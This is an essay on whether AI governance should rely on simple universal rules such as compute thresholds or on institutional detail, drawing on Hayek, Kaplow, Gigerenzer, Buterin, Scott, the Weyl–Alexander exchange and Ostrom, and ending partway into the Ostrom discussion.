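# Simple Universal Rules and Institutional Detail in AI Governance: The Engineer's Preference and Its Risks

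## What is meant by a simple universal mechanism

AI governance is the body of laws, company commitments and proposed treaties that direct how people build and use artificial intelligence. Engineers and computer scientists have written a good deal of it, and critics have long complained that such people favour clean, general rules for public problems and discount the work of carrying them out. The complaint matters for AI because a rule that is sound on paper can still suffer an implementation failure, meaning that it goes wrong when somebody has to measure the thing it names, enforce it, or update its numbers after the technology has changed.

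Weyl (2019), an economist who says he grew up in the culture he is criticising, argues in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* that technocrats start with an abstract goal about human welfare, derive a series of more measurable targets from it, and optimise those. They treat objections from people without formal training as noise or meddling. He names AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, as one of the projects that work this way. Wang (2025) makes a similar point in *Empire of Engineers* about China's leaders, many of whom trained as engineers. He writes that "Engineers often treat social issues as math exercises," and points out that the one-child policy and zero-Covid both have a number in their names.

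*Policy vs. Technology* gives a smaller example, a technologist's recollection of campaigning against the Clipper Chip. The US National Security Agency had designed this encryption chip so that the government could decrypt calls. Ed Markey, then a congressman, opposed forcing phone makers to install it but still wanted the campaigners to find a compromise with the FBI. This startled the technologists, who "thought having the right answer was enough".

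Not everyone accepts this picture of engineers. In *Why engineers beat lawyers*, Sutherland (2026) cites an engineer friend's point that an engineer's work is tested against reality, which should make engineers less able than most people to cling to a grand theory.

### Few inputs, no exceptions, no discretion

A simple universal mechanism is a rule with few inputs and few or no exceptions that applies to everyone in the same way. Any such rule comes with some institutional detail, meaning the offices, exceptions, appeals, data systems and habits through which people carry it out.

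The definition combines three properties. A rule has few inputs when its result depends on a small number of facts, such as a person's age. It has no exceptions when the same condition applies to everyone, with no negotiated carve-outs. It leaves no discretion when the official applying it only has to look up or count something, without making a judgment.

Legal theorists also separate these properties, though they divide them slightly differently. Mahoney and Sanchirico (2004), in *General and Specific Legal Rules*, distinguish precise commands from vague ones, simple rules from complex ones (a contrast they take from the legal scholar Richard Epstein), and general rules from specific ones. They illustrate the last contrast with a story from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, in which a Vermont farmer sued another farmer for breaking a churn. The justice of the peace found nothing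 about churns in the statutes and ruled for the defendant. A general rule about damage to property would have settled the case. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, likewise separates how detailed a law is from whether its content is set before or after people act.

In practice, rules often have some of these properties without the others. Epstein counts liability for negligence as a simple rule, and it applies to everyone, but it leaves courts a great deal to decide. Some cities assign children to schools with an algorithm that requires no official judgment once it runs, but it uses the ranked preferences of thousands of families, and few parents could explain how it reached its result. Weyl criticises designs of this sort, and part of his remedy is more simplicity. He wants experts to produce designs that they can explain plainly enough for the public to scrutinise and reuse. A critic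 of technocrats can therefore favour simple rules, and a preference for formal methods does not always mean a preference for simple ones.

A flat payment to every resident is about as universal as a policy can be, and the entitlement has almost no inputs. But *A disarmingly simple idea?* (De Wispelaere and Stirton, 2012) identifies three practical bottlenecks in delivering it: keeping a register of the whole eligible population, running payment methods that reach all of them, and overseeing the scheme, which is awkward because the spirit of the policy is against monitoring the people it pays. To keep the register, an office has to know who has been born, who has died and who has moved abroad. If the register misses someone, the benefit fails to reach a person it was meant for. This is called an exclusion error, and it can occur in a universal scheme as well as a targeted one.

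A limit based on the amount of computation used to train an AI model is simple, but universal only in a weak sense. It has a single input and, in its pure form, no exceptions and no discretion. It applies to anyone who reaches the threshold, but only a few developers train models on such a large scale. It is therefore much less universal than a flat payment, which everyone receives.

### Rules and standards

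So far "rule" has meant any settled way of deciding. Lawyers, especially American ones, also use the word more narrowly, in contrast with "standard". A rule in this narrow sense, such as a speed limit, fixes its content in advance, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves some of its content to later judgment.

Waldron (2015), in *How to Do Things with Standards*, takes his examples from the US Constitution. The requirement that a president be at least thirty-five is a rule, with a number that can be publicly checked against a birth certificate. The ban on "excessive" bail and on "cruel and unusual" punishments is a standard, because a judge has to evaluate something before applying it. Waldron focuses on who makes the value judgment. Lawmakers make all of it when they write a rule, but leave some of it to the police officer or the court when they write a standard.

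People in a mixed society disagree about what is cruel or excessive, so a person subject to a standard may be unable to predict whose opinion will decide the case. A rule avoids this problem by drawing a clear but arbitrary line. Nothing morally important happens on a thirty-fifth birthday, but the drafters had to put the line somewhere. Rules can therefore be over-inclusive, catching cases they had no reason to catch, and under-inclusive, missing cases they should have caught. A speed limit penalises a careful driver who exceeds it on an empty road at dawn, but not someone who drives at exactly the limit in thick fog.

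The line between the two is not sharp. For example, it is unclear whether "unusual" is a matter of counting or of judgment. A norm can also allow no exceptions and still leave plenty of discretion. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment outright, but deciding what counts as such treatment takes judgment.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The framers presumably cared about maturity, but they wrote down an age because a clerk can check it. Age here is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what the rule-maker cares about. Most rules with few inputs rely on proxies because the things people care about, such as health, learning and safety, can rarely be measured by a single number.

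In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. Goodhart's law now usually refers to a broader claim, that a measure tends to stop reflecting what it is meant to measure once people are rewarded or penalised based on it.

A call centre manager might notice that the best staff handle the most calls per hour. Before anyone is rewarded for it, this figure is a fair guide to skill, because skilled staff solve problems quickly. If the manager then ties bonuses to it, staff can raise it by getting better at the job, which is slow, or by hurrying callers off the line, which is easy. Some will hurry callers, and the figure will rise but will no longer be a good guide to who solves problems.

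*Seeing Like a Data Structure*, an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, gives real examples from the internet. Restaurants have named themselves "Thai Food Near Me" to appear in mapping app searches, and podcasters mispronounce words on purpose because platforms count listeners' corrections as engagement.

The law describes a tendency, and some proxies are more exposed to it than others, depending largely on how easily people can change the measure without changing what it stands for. For example, it is hard for a would-be president to get around the minimum age of thirty-five, but a restaurant can change its name in an afternoon.

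### Triggers and caps

A numerical threshold in a law can be either a trigger or a cap. A trigger starts duties or scrutiny once someone crosses it. In many countries, for example, a small business must register for sales tax and file forms once its turnover passes a set figure, but it may keep growing. A cap forbids anyone to cross the threshold, like the weight limit on a bridge.

Proposals for AI include both. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) discusses using thresholds to trigger duties such as disclosing information, submitting to outside assessment or reporting harmful incidents. At the other end, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Ramiah and colleagues' proposed "Global Compute Pause Button", which would combine compute caps with offline licensing and chip registries.

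Some proposals set a cap and a condition for lifting it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that under this proposal developers would promise not to exceed common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. Within two weeks, Kaplan (2026) replied for the rival company Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcoming shared measures but listing three drawbacks of basing a limit on perplexity.

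### Four recurring cases

Arguments about simple universal mechanisms return again and again to the same few examples.

Universal basic income, or UBI, is a regular cash payment to every person, with no means test or work requirement. The claim that people have a right to such an income goes back at least to Thomas Paine in the eighteenth century, according to *The basics of basic income*. Technology enthusiasts, led by the start-up investor Y Combinator and Elon Musk, see it as an answer to machines replacing low-skilled workers. Libertarians like it because it would reduce the dealings between state and citizen to a single transfer, according to the University of Bath's *Back to the future*.

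A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in matching copies so that no single owner can secretly alter it. The program holds assets and moves them automatically when its conditions are met, as a vending machine releases a drink for the right coins. Its promoters hoped it would leave courts and officials with little to interpret. The best-known test of that hope was The DAO, an investment fund that ran on such a program in 2016. Interest in writing law as code has since spread to AI, and *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that making law programmable is probably the first step towards communicating ethics to AI systems.

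A single performance measure is a number that a government or company uses to judge a whole organisation. A health ministry may rank hospitals by how long patients wait, and an education ministry may rank schools by how many pupils pass an exam. The number is a proxy for good care or good teaching, and managers' careers can depend on it.

Compute thresholds are amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It doesn't include inference compute, which the trained model uses each time it answers or acts. Operations are counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations), each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. 10^25 is a one followed by twenty-five zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as large. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would need about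 116 days to reach 10^25 and a little over three years to reach 10^26. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 and California set its at 10^26. Lawmakers in both places wanted to identify frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and used training compute as a proxy for capability.

### Three positions

Opinion on all four cases divides roughly three ways. Defenders of simple universal rules hold that a rule with few inputs and no exceptions is harder for lobbyists and officials to bend, and easier for outsiders to check, than a more detailed one. Defenders of institutional detail, including Weyl, hold that every formal scheme leaves out something its designers could not foresee, so people outside the designers' circle need to be able to correct it while it is running, not only after the results are in. Bommasani and colleagues draw on both views and accept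 imperfect thresholds as necessary tools, provided that someone has a working procedure for changing the number or replacing the measure.

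## The case for simple universal rules

Supporters of simple universal rules come from political philosophy, law, psychology and the cryptocurrency world. They argue that such rules leave officials less room to abuse power, take less effort to apply, work better when information is poor, and help people who distrust each other agree that they are being treated fairly. They mean different things by "simple", which affects how widely each argument applies.

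### Predictability and limited power

In *The Road to Serfdom*, Friedrich Hayek (1944) argued that a government should use force only under rules it has announced beforehand, so that people can foresee what it will do and plan around it. He compared such rules to signposts, and central planning to ordering people down a particular road. An authority that has to decide how many pigs farmers will raise, or how many buses will run, must weigh one group's interests against another's each time, because no general principle supplies the answer, and in the end somebody's opinion decides.

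Part of Hayek's argument is that people on the spot know most about the circumstances that bear on their decisions, but can use that knowledge only if they can predict the state's actions. They can predict those actions only if they follow from rules that don't depend on the circumstances of the moment. The rest of his argument is about impartiality. If lawmakers can foresee exactly which people a measure will help, they choose those people over others by passing it. Hayek concluded that lawmakers can be impartial only when they do not know whom a rule will benefit, and he admitted that it sounds odd to count ignorance as a virtue. He wrote in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that people who obey general laws of this kind are "not subject to another man's will", in a passage that the blogger DBx (2024) reprints in *Quotation of the Day*.

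Hayek even held that a rule's lack of exceptions may matter more than its content. His example is driving on the left or the right, where either works as long as everyone does the same. The example suits his argument because hardly anyone gains or loses from the choice, which is true of few laws. He also conceded that general rules produce economic inequality, claiming only that nobody designs it to affect particular people in particular ways.

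Richard Epstein applied the argument to American law in *Simple Rules for a Complex World* (1995). As Rajagopalan and Rizzo (2021) summarise his view in *Introduction to the special issue on the importance of Simple Rules*, choosing the best rule for each situation, as scholars in his field usually try to do, can make the legal system as a whole far too complex. He thought the combined costs of compliance, enforcement and uncertainty probably exceeded the benefits of American regulation. He wanted to reduce most of the law to a few principles. People own themselves, and whoever first takes possession of an unowned thing owns it. People may exchange goods and labour by consent, and must compensate anyone whose person or property they harm. The government must pay for the property it takes. In a passage quoted in the Cato Institute's *Simple Rules for a Complex World*, Epstein also writes that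 complexity tends to give power over decisions to people who lack the necessary information and have interests of their own.

One objection is that a general rule can still be oppressive. Butler (2026), in *Hayek's Law, Legislation and Liberty*, a sympathetic guide by the director of a free-market think tank, points out that a large majority might want to ban alcohol or close every business on the Sabbath, and both laws would be perfectly general. Hayek also let governments override general rules in an emergency, although he warned that emergencies had always served as a pretext for eroding liberty. By the 1970s he accepted that generality and predictability were necessary but not sufficient. He wanted governments to be restrained also by a sense of what is feasible and by shared values such as fairness. A defender can still say that a general ban is harder to pass than a targeted one because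 it also binds the people who vote for it, but this gives little protection against an alcohol ban if those voters don't drink.

Epstein faces a different difficulty. Feldman (1996) argues in *Libertarianism With a Twist* that Epstein's rules look simple only until someone has to apply them. Courts have worked hard to define "necessity" and aggression against property, and "ownership" and "market value" are no clearer when money depends on them. Epstein defines a simple rule as one that is cheap to comply with, but Feldman notes that a rule that costs citizens little to obey may cost the government a lot to enforce, and that it takes experts to find out which rules are cheap.

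Defenders have responded by making some concessions. Rizzo, in an essay for the 2021 special issue, says that the important property is abstraction, not simplicity. An abstract rule does not mention particular people or purposes, and it can be separated from the other rules in the system. Epstein (2006), in *The Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, recommends simple methods for private disputes, such as judging conduct by its outcome or dividing a loss by a fixed formula. He grants that government action is a harder case, in which the best strategy is usually to split power between several bodies and limit their discretion. This is a large concession when the rule is a regulation, although Epstein (2023), in *A Modern Defense of Simple Rules for a Complex World*, still considered the general case as relevant as it had been 28 years earlier.

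### The cost of writing and applying a law

Kaplow compares rules and standards on cost rather than liberty. A rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers have to work out its content before anyone acts. A standard costs more to apply, because people have to predict how a court will interpret it, and the court then has to decide what it required. Since the law is written once but applied repeatedly, the argument for a rule gets stronger the more often the regulated situation arises.

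Suppose a government wants to control how workshops store solvent (the figures here are invented). It could set a limit of 200 litres per room. This rule costs $1,000,000 to research and write, but only $20 per case to apply, since the owner or inspector just reads some labels. Or it could require workshops to store solvent "safely", which costs $100,000 to write but $500 per case to apply, since somebody has to consult an expert.

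| Cases | Total cost of the 200-litre rule | Total cost of the "safely" standard |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,002,000 | $150,000 |
| 1,875 | $1,037,500 | $1,037,500 |
| 50,000 | $2,000,000 | $25,100,000 |

The rule is cheaper above 1,875 cases. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. A workshop owner can count litres, but one told only to be safe may guess wrong about what that means, or not try hard to find out.

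These totals leave out the harm a crude rule does when it gets a case wrong. Suppose the 200-litre limit is wrong in one case in ten, because it restricts a well-ventilated workshop or permits a dangerous basement. If each mistake costs $1,000, that adds an average of $100 per case, and the break-even point rises to about 2,370 cases. If each mistake costs $5,000, the rule costs $520 per case and the standard $500, so the standard is cheaper however many cases there are. This calculation favours the standard, since it assumes that experts and courts never make mistakes.

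Lawmakers could reduce the errors by writing a more detailed rule, with one limit for ventilated rooms and another for basements. This is a good defence of rules, but not of simple ones. In *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, Kaplow (1995) argues that a more complex rule gives better control over behaviour because it can distinguish between acts with different consequences. But it also takes more effort to understand and apply, and some people will decide not to learn it. On this account, a simple rule is best when the extra distinctions are worth less than the effort of learning and applying them.

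Rajagopalan and Tabarrok, whose essay Rajagopalan and Rizzo also summarise, use examples from India to argue that simple rules matter most in states with little administrative capacity. When officials cannot fully enforce a complex rule, they enforce it arbitrarily, and violations and corruption spread. The government may then respond with more rules and criminal penalties, which its officials cannot enforce either.

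The cost argument is strong for a benefit that an office pays to millions of people, and it is part of the case for universal benefits. It is weaker for a rule that covers a handful of AI developers, because a regulator could study each one. If the technology also forces lawmakers to rewrite the rule every year, the cost of each rewrite is spread over only one year's cases.

### Crude rules in an uncertain world

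In Kaplow's analysis, people accept a cruder rule because it saves money. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that a crude rule can also be more accurate than a sophisticated one, even when information and computation are free. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reviews the evidence for heuristics, rules of thumb that ignore some of the available information. One of them, tallying, counts the reasons on each side and gives them all equal weight. Another, take-the-best, starts with the most reliable cue and stops at the first one that distinguishes the two options. Someone guessing which of two cities is larger might ask which one has a football team in the top league. If only one does, they guess that city and ignore everything else they know about the two.

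In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein used 20 data sets to compare both heuristics with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that calculates the best weight for each cue. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher drop-out rate, given facts such as pupils' writing scores. Each method learned from one half of the data and predicted the other half. Regression fitted the first half best, but on average both heuristics beat it on the second. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues on average, compared with 7.7 for regression. When Gigerenzer and Brighton's research group asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

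The explanation comes from a formula in statistics:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

When a method is applied to many samples from the same population, its bias is the distance between its average prediction and the truth, and its variance is how much its predictions vary from one sample to another. Noise is randomness that no method could predict. Collins's *Heuristics and the bias-variance trade-off* uses school drop-out rates as an example. A model that leaves out a relevant factor will be biased. If a model includes the school's colours, it may appear to fit the data better, but only because of a coincidence in that sample, and its next predictions will be worse.

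Suppose a crude rule has a bias of 3 and a variance of 1, while a detailed rule has a bias of 1 and a variance of 12. Apart from noise, which is the same for both, the crude rule has an expected squared error of 9 + 1 = 10, and the detailed rule has 1 + 12 = 13. The crude rule is more accurate despite having three times the bias because, as *Why we need biased AI* (2022) points out, accuracy depends on the trade-off between bias and variance.

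More data can reverse the result. In many settings variance falls roughly in inverse proportion to sample size, while the bias of a crude rule stays the same. With four times as much data, the crude rule's error would be 9 + 0.25 = 9.25, and the detailed rule's would be 1 + 3 = 4. The detailed rule would need only about 38 per cent more data to match the crude rule, and beyond that it would have the lower error. But the extra data must reflect the conditions in which people will use the rule. If those conditions keep changing, old records become less useful and the detailed rule never gets the benefit of a large sample.

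Early studies found that tallying succeeded when the outcome was hard to predict, when there were at most ten cases for each cue, and when the cues overlapped. *Opium in science and society* (2018) distinguishes uncertainty, which suits heuristics, from known risk, which suits more complex strategies. A motor insurer with millions of similar claims faces something close to known risk, unlike a regulator of a new technology with three serious accidents on record.

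Many researchers who model the mind in Bayesian terms, as a system that updates its beliefs by the laws of probability, doubt that ignoring evidence is ever an advantage in itself, because in their models extra evidence should never hurt. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) describes these researchers and the defenders of heuristics as largely arguing past each other, and proposes a reconciliation. A Bayesian model that includes uncertainty about how reliable its evidence is may end up making the same computation as a heuristic. If so, a good enough complex method need not lose to a simple one, but regulators facing a new problem often don't have such a method.

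The bigger problem is applying these results to law. Cities don't acquire football teams to mislead people estimating their populations, but companies do change their behaviour in response to a rule, and a rule with one input gives them only one thing to manipulate. Fernández-Villaverde partly answers this in his essay in the 2021 special issue, which argues against replacing simple legal rules with ones that a machine-learning system has fitted to past data. People adjust to any new policy, so earlier data may no longer predict their behaviour, a problem economists call the Lucas critique. Complexity therefore doesn't protect a rule against strategic behaviour, and a finely fitted rule may lose more accuracy than a simple one. But this does not show that a single measure is hard to game. Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, took the argument for simple heuristics into bank regulation,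 where strategic behaviour is a constant problem.

### Neutrality that strangers can see

In *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle* (2020), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, considers how people who do not trust each other can accept a common system. He calls a system credibly neutral if people can easily see, just from its design, that it does not discriminate for or against anyone in particular. "Anyone who mines a block gets 2 ETH" passes this test (mining adds records to the blockchain, and ETH is Ethereum's currency), but giving Bob 1,000 coins because he has written a lot of good code does not. Bob may well deserve the coins, but it is much easier to verify who has mined a block than who has done valuable work as a developer.

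The word "credibly" matters here. Participants have to see that the system is fair, and they also have to see that everyone else can see it. Otherwise they will worry that the others might abandon it tomorrow. Buterin gives four rules for designers:

- Do not write specific people or outcomes into the system.
- Publish the code and let anyone verify that the system is following it.
- Keep it simple.
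- Do not change it too often.

He wants rules to be simple because complexity lets designers hide favours. With fifty parameters that interact in complex ways, a designer can probably find settings that produce almost any desired result. With one or two, the designer might still favour a broad group such as the rich, but will find it hard to favour a few friends. The same reasoning supports leaving the rules alone. Over time, the original designer becomes less able to foresee who will benefit, but each revision is a new chance to favour people whose circumstances are now known. This is very close to Hayek's argument about impartiality.

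Buterin concedes that no system is completely neutral, and that even mining rewards favour people with access to hardware and cheap electricity. He criticises "neutrality maximalism", the view that if something cannot be done with complete neutrality, it should not be done at all. Blockchains that reward miners but not developers treat everyone within each group alike, but they neglect the development work they depend on. A credibly neutral system can also be terrible, as many people say of patents. He would therefore accept an imperfectly neutral arrangement in the short term, with safeguards such as a limit on the money involved, an expiry date unless people renew it, or an easy way for users to leave. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin on Why Ethereum Must Stay Neutral*, he wants Ethereum's basic layer to be neutral but does not ask the same of its users, who can disagree with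 him about almost everything.

A single parameter may be enough to favour a company, but everybody can see when it changes. When only a few developers train models near a compute threshold, lawmakers can work out which companies will fall on each side of it, whereas Hayek and Buterin rely on lawmakers not knowing whom a rule will favour. Lawmakers can spare a company by raising the threshold, but this also spares every other company below the new line, including ones that did not exist when the lawmakers chose it. A special exemption deep in a long statute is harder to notice and easier to confine to one firm.

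### What the position predicts

If these arguments are right, companies subject to a simple universal rule should spend less effort lobbying for exceptions. Charles Delmotte makes this case for taxes in his contribution to the 2021 special issue. He proposes one deduction rule for all business expenses and investments, which would leave politicians fewer ways to reward particular industries. Businesses could still lobby for a more generous rule, but they would have to share any gain with every other taxpayer. The prediction would fail if companies lobbied just as hard over the number set by the rule.

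Simple rules should also lead to fewer errors than finely tuned ones when conditions are new, but lose that advantage when conditions are stable and data plentiful. In monetary policy, the Taylor rule, named after the economist John Taylor, sets a central bank's interest rate from two inputs: how far inflation is from its target and how far national output is from its potential. Rajagopalan and Rizzo report that central banks have moved far from this approach since the period before the global financial crisis. Taylor still defends simple rules as a guide. Central bankers were facing very unusual conditions, in which, according to the argument from heuristics, they should have trusted a simple rule more. Their departure shows that experienced officials may see novelty as a reason for discretion, though it does not prove the argument wrong.

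Finally, a simple rule should be easier for outsiders to check. A resident who knows that everyone receives the same payment can tell at once if theirs has not arrived. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler have defended training compute as a basis for AI regulation partly because it is relatively easy to measure and verify. But Buterin asked for publicly verifiable execution as well as simple rules. Anyone can read a threshold of 10^26 operations in an AI statute, but the records of how many operations a company has used usually belong to the company or its cloud provider. Without them, a journalist or a rival cannot tell whether the company has crossed the threshold.

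## The case for institutional detail

Defenders of institutional detail think that nearly every simple rule, like a compute threshold, depends on records and working habits that the rule does not mention and its designers may not know about. The political scientist James C. Scott made this argument famous in *Seeing Like a State* (2020, first published in 1998).

### A forest planted to fit its tables

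Scott calls something legible when officials can understand it from their offices, through maps, counts and tables. He accepts that any analysis has to leave things out, but he worries about a state powerful enough to remake the world until it matches the simplified picture. His model case is the scientific forestry that developed in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800.

The state judged its forests more or less by one number, the timber revenue they could yield each year. Villagers had many other uses for the trees. They fed the leaves to cattle, made fences and bedding from the branches, and used the bark for tanning and medicine. None of this brought in revenue, so officials mostly ignored it.

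Even the one number was hard to estimate. Foresters had traditionally divided a forest into as many plots as the trees took years to grow, and cut one plot a year, assuming that equal areas would yield equal amounts of wood. But their maps were poor, and the valuable large trees grew unevenly. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann tried a more exact method on a carefully surveyed sample plot. His assistants walked through it side by side with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree, and marked every tree with the colour for its size. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so the nails left over showed how many trees of each size the plot held. The foresters could then use these counts to estimate the trees in the whole forest.

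Mathematicians next worked out how much saleable wood a standard tree, or *Normalbaum*, contained at each size. They started from the volume of a cone and checked the results against real trees. The resulting tables, arranged by size and age, let a forester estimate a forest's stock, growth and yield with only a few field tests.

The simplification was only on paper until foresters began to grow forests that suited the tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. Norway spruce became the favourite because it was hardy, fast-growing and valuable. A crew with little experience could manage such a forest by following a few standard rules.

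The new forests achieved what the foresters cared about. They reversed the decline in the wood supply and raised the return on the land, and foresters around the world copied them. Villagers lost their grazing, food and medicines, but the foresters had never counted these. Because a crop of trees could take eighty years to mature, problems with the timber itself became obvious only after the second planting. A forestry expert whom Scott quotes estimated that production fell by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first crop had apparently grown so well because it drew on soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Foresters had cleared away the brush and dead wood that would have replenished that soil. Pests that specialised in spruce multiplied, and storms could flatten large areas of trees of the same age.

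The German foresters were also among the first to recognise the damage, and they responded with what they called forest hygiene. They went on planting a single species, but they put up nesting boxes to replace the hollow trees, reintroduced spiders, and raised ant colonies that local schoolchildren looked after.

The figure of 20 to 30 per cent compares later spruce with earlier spruce, so it doesn't show that the old mixed forest would have produced more timber. A state facing a wood shortage might reasonably have planted spruce anyway. The usual examples of Goodhart's law involve people gaming the numbers, but this case shows that a harmful simplification can succeed by its own measure for eighty years even when nobody is gaming them.

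The forestry example also limits the argument that crude rules do well when knowledge is poor, because ignoring a factor is much riskier when applying the rule also removes it. Guessing a city's size from its football team does not change the city, but the foresters left the undergrowth out of their calculations and then cleared it.

Scott calls the knowledge that such schemes push aside *metis*, a Greek word he uses for the practical skill people acquire by doing a job in a particular place. Much of it is hard to write down. Managing an old forest took a lot of it, because no two parts were alike. The uniform forest needed much less, which saved money but also meant that fewer people had to know the forest well.

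### What designers do not hear

Weyl applies Scott's argument to economists and technologists. Any formal model leaves something out, since a model that included everything would be as large as the world. Designers also tend to come from a narrow part of society, and can easily miss an omission that doesn't affect people like themselves. They invite the public to respond through votes, bets and "likes", or to judge the final results. Weyl points out that experts write papers and argue in seminars when they communicate with each other, which suggests they know how little a vote or a price can convey.

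Waiting for final results can be disastrous. Weyl's most serious example is the famine in Soviet Ukraine in the early 1930s. In his account, Stalin's circle wanted to take as much grain as Ukraine could spare, but dismissed warnings of shortage as nationalist propaganda and often punished the people who sent them. Fewer people sent warnings, and by the time the evidence was overwhelming, it was too late. Historians disagree about how far Stalin intended the deaths, so the famine may not have been the unintended result of planning that Weyl describes.

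His example from technology is less extreme. Companies adjust their products through short experiments, so they choose measures that change quickly, such as how much time people spend on a site. People who live with the effects may see harm long before it shows up in these measures, if it ever does.

As a remedy, Weyl wants designs with more "fidelity", which take in information that earlier designs left out, and more "legibility", so that outsiders can understand and criticise them. These goals conflict, because a design that is truer to the world is usually more complicated. He would give up some theoretical efficiency for both. For example, very few people can follow the auctions in which governments sell combinations of radio licences, while a property website with posted prices is clear to anyone.

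Weyl is himself a mechanism designer, an economist who devises rules, such as auctions and voting systems, meant to produce good collective results from individual choices. His best-known proposals are in *Radical Markets*, a book he wrote with Eric Posner. In *Why I Am not a Market Radical*, Weyl (2020) criticised the book for treating people as isolated individuals. One of the book's proposals is quadratic voting, in which people spend tokens on the issues they care about, and each person's votes equal the square root of the tokens spent. Someone who spends 100 tokens casts 10 votes, and needs 400 tokens to cast 20.

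Suppose a married couple who agree about everything spend 100 tokens each. They cast 20 votes as two people, but would cast about 14 if the system treated them as one person spending 200 tokens. Weyl thinks the right answer is almost always in between, and the same goes for colleagues or members of a church. But the formula doesn't account for how close people are, so tight-knit groups are likely to dominate. Weyl argues that what designers usually call collusion is the ordinary social life that the system was supposed to support.

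He also reported that people had widely adopted the book's ideas, and that he knew of no large-scale harm. This counts somewhat against his argument, although he expected problems to appear as the schemes grew.

### Does the argument prove too much?

In a 2021 Astral Codex Ten post, *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, the blogger Scott Alexander replied by describing several policies in the language that critics use for technocratic disasters. In compulsory vaccination, experts relied on mathematical models and overrode a hostile public, including tens of thousands who rallied against the smallpox vaccine in nineteenth-century England. In school desegregation, nine unelected judges overruled thousands of American communities. Interstate highway planners laid a standard grid of roads across the country despite hundreds of local revolts. If the same description fits these policies as well as it fits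 Brasília, Brazil's much-criticised planned capital, nobody can use it to predict which schemes will fail. Alexander also wondered whether the well-known disasters are famous because they are rare.

Alexander added that Weyl's examples don't match Weyl's definition of technocracy as rule by formally trained experts who optimise and experiment. Robert Moses, who rebuilt much of New York, had no training in city planning, and Brasília's architect did not build a trial village first. Alexander also noticed that Weyl and Scott use "legible" in opposite senses. Scott means that officials can understand the population, and Weyl means that the population can understand the officials' plans. A plan can easily be legible in both senses and still be bad. The advantages of straight roads and identical apartment blocks are easy to state, while residents may only be able to say that the place doesn't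 feel like home.

Alexander defends mechanisms mainly on the grounds that they are meant to constrain people. In the 1920s, American college deans replaced admission by test scores with a broader judgment of each applicant, because the tests were letting in more Jewish students than the deans wanted. A formula can also be biased, but only crudely, and everyone can inspect it. This argument is close to Buterin's case for credible neutrality. Alexander also cites research in which a formula diagnosed psychosis better than doctors did. Doctors who could see the formula's answer and overrule it usually did worse than the formula alone. He was unsure whether these findings apply to social policy.

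In his response in *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl conceded that he had been wrong or poorly informed about some beliefs of the rationalist community, a movement to improve human reasoning to which Alexander belongs. He denied opposing mechanisms, which he had spent his career designing, but objected to adopting them without justifying them to people who think differently. He also disputed two of the counterexamples, arguing that desegregation followed decades of community activism and that Taiwan, which he considered the most successful country in the Covid pandemic, had deliberately avoided the technocratic approach.

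Strange Loop Canon's *On Scott contra Weyl* agreed with Weyl about desegregation and counted the highways as a success, partly because planners changed routes after public protests. But Alexander had written that some of those roads went through areas with less political influence, so public pressure corrected the plan for some people at the expense of others.

The vaccination example, which Weyl's reply did not address, is a strong one. It shows that designers with formal models and little interest in public objections sometimes get things right. But Strange Loop Canon observes that the outcomes in Alexander's cases are all easy to see. If a vaccination campaign fails, people fall ill and doctors notice, whereas the foresters had to wait for a second crop to see that their method had failed. This suggests a narrower version of Weyl's claim, that designers can correct themselves when results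 are quick and obvious but need to hear from outsiders when results are slow or affect people they never meet.

Weyl's remedy is weaker than his diagnosis. Strange Loop Canon doubts that most citizens want to answer questions about policy design, and notes that British suggestion boxes have achieved little. Those who do respond may have their own interests. Alexander says that when San Francisco Bay Area planners consult residents about new housing, the residents usually say to build nothing.

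### Lobsters and the search for panaceas

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people manage shared resources such as fisheries and forests, and she was more specific than Weyl about when local knowledge matters. *Going beyond panaceas* (Ostrom, Janssen and Anderies, 2007) defines a panacea as one type of governance applied to every environmental problem. Community ownership counts as one, as do privatisation and state control. A companion article, *A diagnostic approach for going beyond panaceas* (Ostrom, 2007), cites Epstein's *Simple Rules for a Complex World* as a sign that people still preferred simple solutions.

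Ostrom mainly criticizes how people had used Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on the "tragedy of the commons". Hardin imagined a pasture open to everyone. Each herder gains directly from adding another animal, while the damage from overgrazing comes later, so the herders ruin the pasture. Ostrom lists the assumptions behind this prediction, including that there are many users, that nobody governs the pasture, and that each herder decides alone for short-term gain.

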